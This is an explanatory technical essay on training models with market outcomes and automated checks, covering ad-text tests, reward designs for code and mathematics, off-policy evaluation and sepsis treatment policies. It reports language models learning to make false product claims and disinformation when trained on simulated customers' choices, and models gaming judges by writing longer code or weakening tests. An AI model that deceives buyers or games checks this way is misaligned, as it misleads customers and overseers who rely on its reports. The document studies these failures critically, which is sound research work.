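The interval for the gain in click-through rate runs from about 1 to 13 percent, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers evidently liked the suggestions, since they used more variations per advertisement. The extra variations may also explain part of the gain, because they give Meta's system more texts to choose from.

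Most advertisers care more about sales than clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used the click-through rate as a proxy for purchases because purchases are too rare and noisy. With 2,000 views and a click-through rate of 3.1 percent, an ad text gets 62 clicks. If 2 percent of those lead to a purchase, it gets about one sale, which is too few to compare two texts. Jiang and colleagues report no effect on purchases. The test is good evidence that a reward model trained on a market result can improve that result.

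### Moloch's Bargain

A model can also win buyers by making false claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions. For each of 1,024 products, the model being trained wrote two pitches, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini each explained their thoughts and chose a pitch.

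The first training method fits the model to the pitch $m_y$ that most customers preferred. The second is a joint loss that also trains the model to predict the customers' thoughts $t_i$:

$$L = -\log\pi(m_y\mid a)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log\pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2),$$

averaged over products, where $a$ is the product description and $\lambda=1$. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check pitches for another 1,024 products for misrepresentation.

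| Model and training | Win rate against untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material and the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), so the gain was not limited to simulated customers.

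The paper's summary reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The increase in sales is a gain of 6.3 percentage points in win rate, and the rise in deception is from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or from about 23 to 27 in 1,024, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more, but its pitches hardly won more customers. The evidence is stronger for social media posts, where Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, although Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. The experiments suggest that training on customers' choices can encourage false claims, but the measured effect in sales was small and uncertain.

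The simulated customers never received a product, so nothing penalised false claims. Counting returns would penalise some of them. Suppose an honest pitch sells to 8 of 100 shoppers, of whom 7 keep the product, and an exaggerated pitch sells to 10, of whom 6 keep it. A reward model trained on purchases would favour the exaggerated pitch, while one trained on kept products would favour the honest one. To reward kept products, the retailer could multiply the predicted chance of a purchase by the predicted chance that the buyer keeps the product, much as Spotify multiplies discoveries by days of listening. The retailer would still need to check pitches against the product descriptions, because some buyers will never discover that a claim was false, such as a claim that a watch case is silicone.

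## How are test results and human judgments combined for code and mathematics?

A verifier can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a program's tests right away, whereas a developer who trains a model on sales has to wait for buyers. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checks cover only part of what people want from a solution, so some developers add a second score from a reward model, a rubric (a list of written criteria) or people's reactions.

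### Training on pass or fail

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 answers pass, the 2 passing answers each have an advantage of 1.62 and the other 6 each have an advantage of −0.54.

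If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens in fewer than 1 percent of groups when each answer has a 50 percent chance of passing, but in 66 percent when the chance is 5 percent. The verifier is therefore least useful on the hardest problems.

Checks also reject correct answers. A simple program may mark 0.5 as wrong because the reference answer is 1/2. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. When rule-based checks of mathematics accept an answer, they are right at least 99 percent of the time, but on average they accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58 percent. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct.

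If the errors are random, their effect on training is easy to calculate. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

A check that accepts 2 percent of wrong answers and rejects 30 percent of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.68, so the signal has about two thirds of its full strength. Random errors mostly slow learning down. One model scored 76 percent on a mathematics test when trained without errors, and 72 percent when researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the training problems. A different model collapsed at an error rate of 30 percent. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones.

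A method called TinyV reduces rejections of correct answers by using a small language model to recheck any answer that the rule-based check rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6 percent longer. It doesn't help with problems where every answer is wrong.

### HERO

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tackles both weaknesses with HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), a method from Meta. HERO combines a rule-based check with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that scores each solution on a continuous scale.

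They first compared several checking methods on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 answers. In the table, recall is the share of correct answers that a method accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
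| Strict rule-based check | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Best rule-based check | 68.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

The reward model can find most of the correct answers that the rules miss, but only by accepting nearly half of the wrong ones. With a stricter threshold, it has lower recall and precision than the best rule-based check. It is therefore a poor replacement for the check, but it may help rank answers to which the check gives the same score.

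AceMath-7B-RM learned from mathematics problems with checkable answers, not from ratings of taste, so its score estimates whether a solution is correct. HERO therefore combines two measures of correctness, and its results don't show that ratings of style or satisfaction would work as well in place of that score.

#### Confining the model's scores

HERO splits the answers to a problem into those that pass the check and those that fail, and rescales the reward model's scores $m$ within each group. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

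$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{m-m_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}} & \text{if the answer fails},\\[2ex] 1-\beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{m-m_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}} & \text{if it passes},\end{cases}$$

where $m_{\min}$ and $m_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the same group. Failing answers get rewards between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and passing answers get rewards between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. As long as $\alpha+\beta$ is less than 1, every passing answer ranks above every failing one.

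Suppose the model gives two correct answers scores of 2 and 5, and two wrong answers scores of 1 and 6. The table compares HERO, using $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, to a plain sum that weights the check at 30 percent and the model's score, divided by 6, at 70 percent.

| Answer | Model's score | HERO's reward | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| Correct | 2 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Wrong | 6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
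| Wrong | 1 | −0.1 | 0.12 |

In this example, the plain sum ranks a wrong answer above a correct one whenever the model's score has more than 60 percent of the weight. If the scores always lie between 0 and 1, giving the model's score less than 50 percent of the weight can never reverse the order.

The narrow ranges limit the reward model's influence only when a problem has both passing and failing answers. If all four answers fail, with scores of 1, 2, 5 and 6, their rewards are −0.1, −0.06, 0.06 and 0.1. GRPO then divides by their standard deviation, which is also small, so the highest-scoring failure gets an advantage of 1.05, slightly more than the best correct answer in the table (1.02). This is how HERO learns from problems where the check gives no signal. Reinforcing that answer is useful if it is nearly right or the check rejected it by mistake, but harmful if it only looks convincing.

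#### Weighting the problems

HERO also gives more weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely. If $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the scores for one problem and $\bar\sigma$ the running average across problems, the weight is

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma_u-\bar\sigma)}}.$$

Tao and colleagues give $w_{\min}=0.5$, $w_{\max}=2$ and $k=5$ in the main text, but 0.4, 3 and 6 in the appendix. With the main-text values, a problem with average standard deviation has a weight of 1.25, which rises to 1.89 if the standard deviation is 0.5 above average and falls to 0.61 if it is 0.5 below. They multiply the reward by this weight, but a factor shared by all answers to a problem cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The weight has to multiply the advantage to have an effect.

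#### Results against each signal alone

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, and 2,000 training problems at a time. The table shows average scores on four tests whose answers are easy to check and two whose answers are hard to check. On those two tests, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Check alone | HERO |
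|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row, and also with a second language model that started from much lower scores. Its advantage was smallest after training on hard-to-check problems, although it should help most with these. Tao and colleagues chose those problems because a generated solution had failed the check, so the set probably includes both problems with unusual answer formats and problems the model got wrong.

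They also tried plain weighted sums of the two signals, with 10, 50 and 90 percent of the weight on the check. On one of the hard tests, which has 250 problems, the sums scored between 60.2 and 61.4, about the same as the check alone (61.0), while HERO scored 73.2. Even the sum with 90 percent on the check did badly, perhaps because the reward model's raw scores cover a much wider range than 0 to 1. HERO scored 69.4 without the weighting of problems, so most of its gain on this test came from how it combines the two signals. Weighting the problems added only about ten correct answers, which could be chance.

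### Sums, gates and constraints

Developers can combine a test result with another score in three general ways. One is a weighted sum, in which a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other. This is reasonable when people would accept that trade, as a shopper might accept slightly worse advice that arrives faster. It makes less sense when a program is well written but doesn't work.

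Adding rewards together also tends to favour the goal that is easiest to learn. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that when one goal is much easier than the other, a model often pursues the easier goal even if the developer gives the harder one more weight. Giving the easier goal a very small weight does not reliably solve this. The theoretical analysis in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found no weight that was safe in all of its settings when training used GRPO.

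A gate counts the second score only if the first is high enough:

$$r = r_1 + \begin{cases} r_2 & \text{if } r_1\ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A gate counts the second score only if the output passes the first check, so a program that fails its tests gets no reward for being short or tidy. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, gates improved performance on the more important goal more than larger weights did. The retailer could use a gate to withhold the reward for satisfaction when a reply contradicts the product description. The disadvantage is that a model that rarely passes the first check learns little from the second score.

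HERO is a less strict gate because it still ranks the failures. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design for coding agents, which are AI systems that edit whole software projects. The reward starts with the reward model's score, between 0 and 1. It increases by 1 if the code passes the tests, stays the same if the code fails, and decreases by 0.5 if the agent does not finish. Agents trained this way solved 54.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, compared with 51.8 percent for agents trained on tests alone. They also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other benchmarks.

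When the second score came from a reward model whose scores poorly reflected the chance of success, results on those four benchmarks fell to between half and two thirds of what tests alone achieved. This reward model picked the best of several attempts about as well as a better-calibrated one, so this common way of evaluating reward models would not have revealed the problem. As in HERO, the reward model learned from test results, so the study does not show what human opinions would add.

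Even with a gate, only the second score separates the answers when they all pass. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight correct answers, one of which has a second score 0.01 lower than the others. If the developer standardises each score separately within the group, as GDPO does, that answer gets a combined score of −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, where the correct ones also have full marks on the second score, each wrong answer gets −1.87. This method can therefore penalise a correct answer for a trivial difference more heavily than it penalises a wrong answer.

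CONCUR prevents this with two constraints on the second score. An answer with a better test result can never have a lower second score, and all answers with a perfect test result get the same second score. With a pass-or-fail check, the second score therefore cannot rank the correct answers, which is the opposite of HERO's choice. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the second score measures. In one experiment by Leng and colleagues, the second scores rewarded short answers and, for writing tasks, also used a reward model. Dropping the second scores raised mathematics results by 7.9 points and lowered writing results by 5.3.

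A developer can also put a constraint on averages. The retailer might maximise satisfaction on condition that buyers keep at least 80 percent of products:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[S]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[Y]\ge 0.8.$$

One way to train for this is to maximise $\mathbb{E}[S]+\lambda(\mathbb{E}[Y]-0.8)$, raising $\lambda$ when the share is below 80 percent and lowering it when the share is above. The retailer then chooses a minimum standard instead of a weight, which is probably easier to discuss with managers than the optimal weights from past experiments. Training would have to use predicted outcomes, so prediction errors could lead the retailer to believe it had met the standard when it had not.

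| Design | A failing answer with a high second score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Can beat a passing answer | The easier goal dominates |
| Gate | Gets no credit for the second score | Little help on hard problems |
| HERO | Beats other failures but no passing answer | Convincing wrong answers when all fail |
| Constraint on averages | Can get a high reward if the average is good enough | Individual bad answers remain |

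### What maintainers reject

All these designs give the test result priority, which makes sense only if work that passes the tests is good. METR's study of code review measured how often experienced maintainers disagree with the tests, using 296 AI-written changes from five models. The changes addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, because the maintainers had accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes. For example, if a model's changes pass the tests on 60 percent of problems and maintainers would accept them on 34 percent, the adjusted acceptance rate is 50 percent and the gap is 10 points. Across the five models, the average gap was 24 points with the adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 35 points without it.

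The 68 percent comes from only 47 changes, so the true figure could plausibly be from 55 to 81 percent. That would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42 and 62 percent. METR's standard error leaves out this uncertainty, so the size of the gap is less certain than it seems.

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a change that had passed the tests. Some changes were too long or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the original problem. Tests of behaviour can't detect the first kind of fault, but better tests could have caught the other two.

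METR's study has limitations besides the missing automatic checks and the lack of a chance to revise. The maintainers came from 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, and because they reviewed old problems, they may have recognised some of the human solutions. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI-written changes. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance, but the difference was much smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among models that were the best available at release.

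### Faults in the tests

Tests written to confirm one particular solution can be too strict, and they can have other faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 public tasks that OpenAI had recommended. An AI-assisted review judged 27 percent of the tasks to be broken, and software engineers judged 34 percent to be broken in a separate review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

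The audit found four kinds of fault:

- The tests require details that the task never mentioned.
- The task description leaves out requirements that the tests enforce.
- The tests cover too little, so incomplete solutions pass.
- The description points to the wrong behaviour.

Only the third fault lets bad work pass, and the other three mostly penalise good work. The best model's score had risen from 23 to 80 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points must come from broken tasks, even if the model solved every sound one.

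More tests can catch more bad code. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates on HumanEval, a popular set of short programming problems, fell by as much as 19 to 29 percent when researchers made its tests 80 times as extensive. Stricter tests can also introduce errors. In another study, 62 percent of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

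Faulty tests also waste training time. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an AI judge that reads each task, explores the project and decides whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. When the judge said the tests matched, it was right about 76 percent of the time on examples labelled by people. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a developer who assumes they are just hard may spend a lot of computing time on them. Removing the tasks the judge rejected improved training results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

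### What shows only after acceptance

Human reviewers can also miss failures. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were meant to speed up software. Of 30 changes that projects had accepted, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not show an improvement. Reviewers would have needed to measure the speed themselves before and after the change.

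Some problems with code take months to appear, such as the need for repairs, security flaws and code that developers avoid changing. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues that evaluations should therefore measure whether code lasts and how much maintenance it needs. A developer who wants to train on such outcomes has to decide which later changes count as repairs. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 15.5 percent of updates to methods, the named blocks of code within a program, were non-essential changes such as renaming.

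*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that they differed more from each other than from human programmers on several measures of quality and maintenance. Outcomes collected from one agent's code may therefore be poor predictors of outcomes for another's.

### Adding rubrics and reactions to tests

Rubrics are a cheaper way to include some of what a reviewer looks for. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an AI agent explore a software project and write a list of criteria for each problem. The criteria covered whether the change was small enough, met the request, avoided tricks such as weakening the tests, and was likely to run properly. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3, and a language model marks it as met ($s_i=1$) or not ($s_i=0$). The score is

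$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A change that meets criteria with weights of 3, 3 and 1 but misses one with a weight of 2 scores 7/9, or 0.78.

Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics to choose among 16 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The chosen attempts passed the hidden tests 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 39.6 percent for a random choice and 50.2 percent for the best alternative method. A perfect choice would have reached 65.6 percent.

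When a change passed the tests but scored low on the rubric, 54 percent of the objections were useful, such as those that identified a missed cause or an unhandled special case. The other 46 percent were redundant, too specific or mistaken. A language model classified the objections, so maintainers might have reached different figures. In these cases, requiring changes to pass the rubric as well as the tests would reject good code almost as often as bad code, so a small bonus for passing changes with high rubric scores seems safer.

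Adding other rewards to test results doesn't always help. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), a model trained on five rewards solved 90.9 percent of the HumanEval problems, while one trained only on the reward from running the code solved 91.5 percent, a difference of one problem out of 164. With a different type of language model, every combination of rewards led to worse results on three of the benchmarks than the model achieved without this training.

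How a rubric assigns credit may also matter. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a rubric score for the whole answer did no better than tests alone on two of four coding benchmarks. Scoring individual steps beat whole-answer scoring on all four, but by less than 1.5 points.

Tests alone are inadequate for web pages because a page can run without errors and still look terrible. The Qwen Team built a judge that operates the page in a browser, records what happens and scores the recording against a rubric. The team used this judge to select training examples, and the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Judges that were given only the code and screenshots provided a worse training signal, because the model learned to get higher scores from them by writing longer code.

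The same team also trained a model on human reactions. It collected 125,528 sessions of experienced engineers using a coding assistant and had a language model classify each of the engineers' replies. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6 percent of the replies were neutral, 20 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. Engineers rarely praised good work and usually just moved on to the next request, so a developer who counted only explicit praise would miss most successes.

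A model trained simply to imitate the sessions solved 54.2 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. Training that instead made the approved parts of the sessions more likely and the rejected parts less likely raised this to 59.8 percent. On an internal benchmark, the share rose from 14.8 to 28.1 percent. Discarding the rejected parts gave worse results than plain imitation, probably because those parts still contained a lot of useful code. Reactions from experts can therefore improve performance on tests, at least when the experts see the work fail.

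A developer could check such reactions and rubric scores against later maintenance. It could save the rubric score of every accepted change, draw a random sample of those changes after six months, and see whether the low-scoring ones had needed more repairs. It could then drop criteria that didn't predict repairs, or correct the scores with the average residual, as the retailer does with its star ratings.

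## Can records of past decisions show how a new policy would do?

A new version of the retailer's assistant has to run for two months before anyone knows how many of its buyers keep their products. The retailer already has outcomes from the old version and wants to use them to predict how the new one would do. Estimating the results of one policy from records made under another is called off-policy evaluation. Hospitals have a stronger reason to want this, because trying a bad treatment policy can kill patients.

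### Three estimators

Suppose the assistant sends each buyer either a plain confirmation (A) or one with tips on using the product (B) after a sale. The old policy chose at random, sending A 90 percent of the time, while the new policy would send B 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 records from the old policy, 900 buyers received A, and 720 of them (80 percent) kept the product. The other 100 received B, and 85 of them kept it.

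Let $x$ be what the retailer knows about a case and $a$ the action. The old policy chooses $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ and the new one with probability $\pi_1(a\mid x)$. The first estimator multiplies each outcome by the ratio of these probabilities:

$$\hat V_{\text{weight}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_1(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

If $q(x,a)$ is the average outcome of an action, the old probability cancels:

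$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a) = \sum_a \pi_1(a\mid x)\,q(x,a).$$

Here the weight is $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ for A and $0.9/0.1 = 9$ for B, so the estimate is $(720/9 + 85\times 9)/1{,}000 = 0.845$. The method needs the correct probabilities, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. It also fails if something missing from the records influenced both the action and the outcome, as when a doctor gives more drugs to patients who look very ill and the records don't show how ill they looked. An assistant that chooses at random avoids this problem.

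The second estimator uses a model $\hat q(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome of each action, and averages the predictions over the new policy's choices. In the example, this gives $0.1\times 0.80 + 0.9\times 0.85 = 0.845$. The retailer doesn't need the old probabilities, but the model's predictions have to be accurate, including for actions that the old policy rarely took. Hidden influences on the action are a problem for this estimator too.

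The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(x_i,\pi_1) + w_i\,\bigl(Y_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\hat q(x,\pi_1)$ is the average prediction under the new policy. This is the residual correction for audit samples, with weights that account for the change of policy. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 80 percent of buyers keep the product after either message. Its own estimate is 0.80. The residuals average 0 for A and 0.05 for B, so the correction adds $100\times 9\times 0.05/1{,}000 = 0.045$ and the total is again 0.845.

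If the model is right but the retailer wrongly believes the old policy sent B 20 percent of the time, weighting alone gives 0.47. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.845, because the residuals average zero whatever their weights. The estimator is unbiased if either the probabilities or the model is right, but not if both are wrong.

### How much the old records are worth

In the example, 90 percent of the total weight falls on the 100 buyers who received B. The effective sample size measures what this costs:

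$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900/81 + 100\times 81} \approx 123.$$

The 1,000 records carry about as much information as 123 outcomes collected under the new policy. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for 1,000 outcomes under the new policy.

The figure of 3.2 is for weighted importance sampling, a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. It has a small bias but is much more stable than the plain estimate. If message B had happened to go to 110 buyers instead of 100, with the same shares keeping the product, the plain estimate would have risen to 0.92 and the weighted estimate would have stayed at 0.845.

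The retailer can prepare for such comparisons by making the old policy more varied. If it had sent B 30 percent of the time, the same 1,000 records would have been as informative as about 370 outcomes. The records would contain no information about B if the retailer had never sent it, which is the same gap that selective labels leave.

#### Why long text is much harder

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weight of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences multiply. Suppose the old model chooses between two options with equal probability at every token, while the new one chooses them with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. The average squared weight is then 1.04 for one token, $1.04^{100}\approx 50$ for 100 tokens and about 2,550 for 200. By this calculation, 1,000 replies of 100 tokens are as informative as about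 20 replies sampled from the new model, and 1,000 replies of 200 tokens are less informative than one.

### Early signals for late outcomes

When outcomes are late and noisy, large weights magnify the noise. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, reduce this problem by weighting early signals instead of actions:

$$w(x,s) = \frac{\pi_1(s\mid x)}{\pi_0(s\mid x)},$$

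where the two probabilities are those of seeing the early signal $s$ under each policy. Suppose 50 percent of buyers give message A a thumbs up and 70 percent do so for message B. The old policy then produces a thumbs up 52 percent of the time and the new one 68 percent. The weights are 1.31 for a thumbs up and 0.67 for none, and the 1,000 records are worth about 907 outcomes instead of 123.

These weights miss any effect of the message that the thumbs up does not reflect. The full estimator therefore adds a prediction model $\hat h$:

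$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[w(x_i,s_i)\,\bigl(Y_i-\hat h(x_i,a_i,s_i)\bigr)+\hat h(x_i,\pi_1)\right].$$

The estimate is unbiased if the early signals capture the whole effect, which is the surrogacy assumption again. It is also unbiased if $\hat h$ gives the right difference in outcomes between actions for cases with the same early signals, even if its predicted outcome levels are wrong.

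In simulations that moderately violated surrogacy, the method's squared error was 36 percent lower than the doubly robust estimator's with 200 records, and 71 percent lower than a surrogate index's with 1,000.

 

Saito and colleagues, four of whom work at Spotify, also tested the method on real records from a music streaming service with more than 1,000 possible recommendations. The test included an experiment in which about four million users received one of three policies for three weeks. The early signals were streams, clicks, likes and dislikes after one week, and the outcome was streaming in week three. The new method's squared error was 8 to 13 percent lower than the doubly robust estimator's. The gain is modest, and a three-week test is weak evidence of how well the method would predict outcomes months away.

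*Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) extends the idea to policies that make a series of decisions by combining a short trial of the new policy with full records from the old one. Early data alone can mislead in such cases. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) cites health programmes in which frequent reminders made people more active at first but later led them to drop out.

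### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the patient's organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American hospital to develop a policy for choosing doses, called the AI Clinician. Every four hours, it assigned the patient to one of 750 states and chose one of five doses of each treatment, which gives 25 combinations. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

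The researchers then applied weighted importance sampling to 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, where they had to use deaths in hospital instead of 90-day deaths. They estimated a value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI policy. A value of 84.5 means that about 8 percent of patients would die, compared with the 16.4 percent who actually died in hospital. Halving deaths would be extraordinary for a disease in which, according to the paper, attempts to develop new treatments had failed for more than a decade, so the size of the estimate is a reason to distrust it.

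#### Criticisms of the evaluation

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to a strange result in the original paper, where a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues had built. Jeter and colleagues argued that the weights leave out difficult cases. If doctors treat a very sick patient aggressively and the patient dies, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

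Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the score for never treating comes only from patients who received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI policy did not benefit from this bias, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also stressed that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for use on patients. Their reply explains the strange result, but it also confirms that the weighting can favor unusually healthy patients. A milder form of the same bias could still affect the AI policy's score.

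Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had measured how few patients such estimates use. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors. The team trained a similar policy on the same hospital's records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended, so all the others had a weight of zero. Those 25 also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

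Prediction models did not solve the problem. On the scale that Gottesman and colleagues used, a value of about 50 would mean that nobody died, but the model's estimate was about 70. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients and many had died, so the algorithm favoured minimal treatment, for which it had almost no data.

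Komorowski and colleagues also cited as evidence that patients died least often when their doses were close to the AI's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so any policy that usually recommends low doses will appear to match the doses given to patients who survived.

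Later work still relies on small effective samples. *Smart Imitator* compares seven learned policies for treating sepsis. Their effective sample sizes range from 80 to 1,266, compared with 37,915 for the doctors' own policy. One of the seven had a lower estimated reward than the doctors' policy (3.5 against 9.4), which suggests it is worse, but also a lower estimated death rate (15 against 21 percent), which suggests it is better.

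### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower decision, which makes evaluation easier. When a patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low, doctors usually give norepinephrine first and may then add vasopressin, a second drug that raises blood pressure. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy decided only whether to start vasopressin.

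The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in four clinical measures:

- lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen;
- average blood pressure;
- the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24;
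- the dose of norepinephrine.

| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from the start of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' under weighted importance sampling (interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19 percent lower when treatment matched the rule (interval 9 to 27 percent).

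These results are less certain than the intervals suggest. The rule would give vasopressin to almost three times as many patients as the doctors did, so it often differs from the recorded treatment. In the smaller Californian test set, the difference in reward was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. The link with survival was no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight. A hidden factor, such as the quality of a hospital's care, could also explain the whole association if it multiplied both the chance of matching the rule and the chance of survival by about 1.46.

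Randomised trials show a smaller benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, cites trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the risk of death was 5 percent lower, with an interval from 13 percent lower to 4 percent higher. These trials mainly tested whether to give the drug, rather than when to start it, so they do not refute the rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial that tests timing more directly, comparing starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 with starting it at 0.4.

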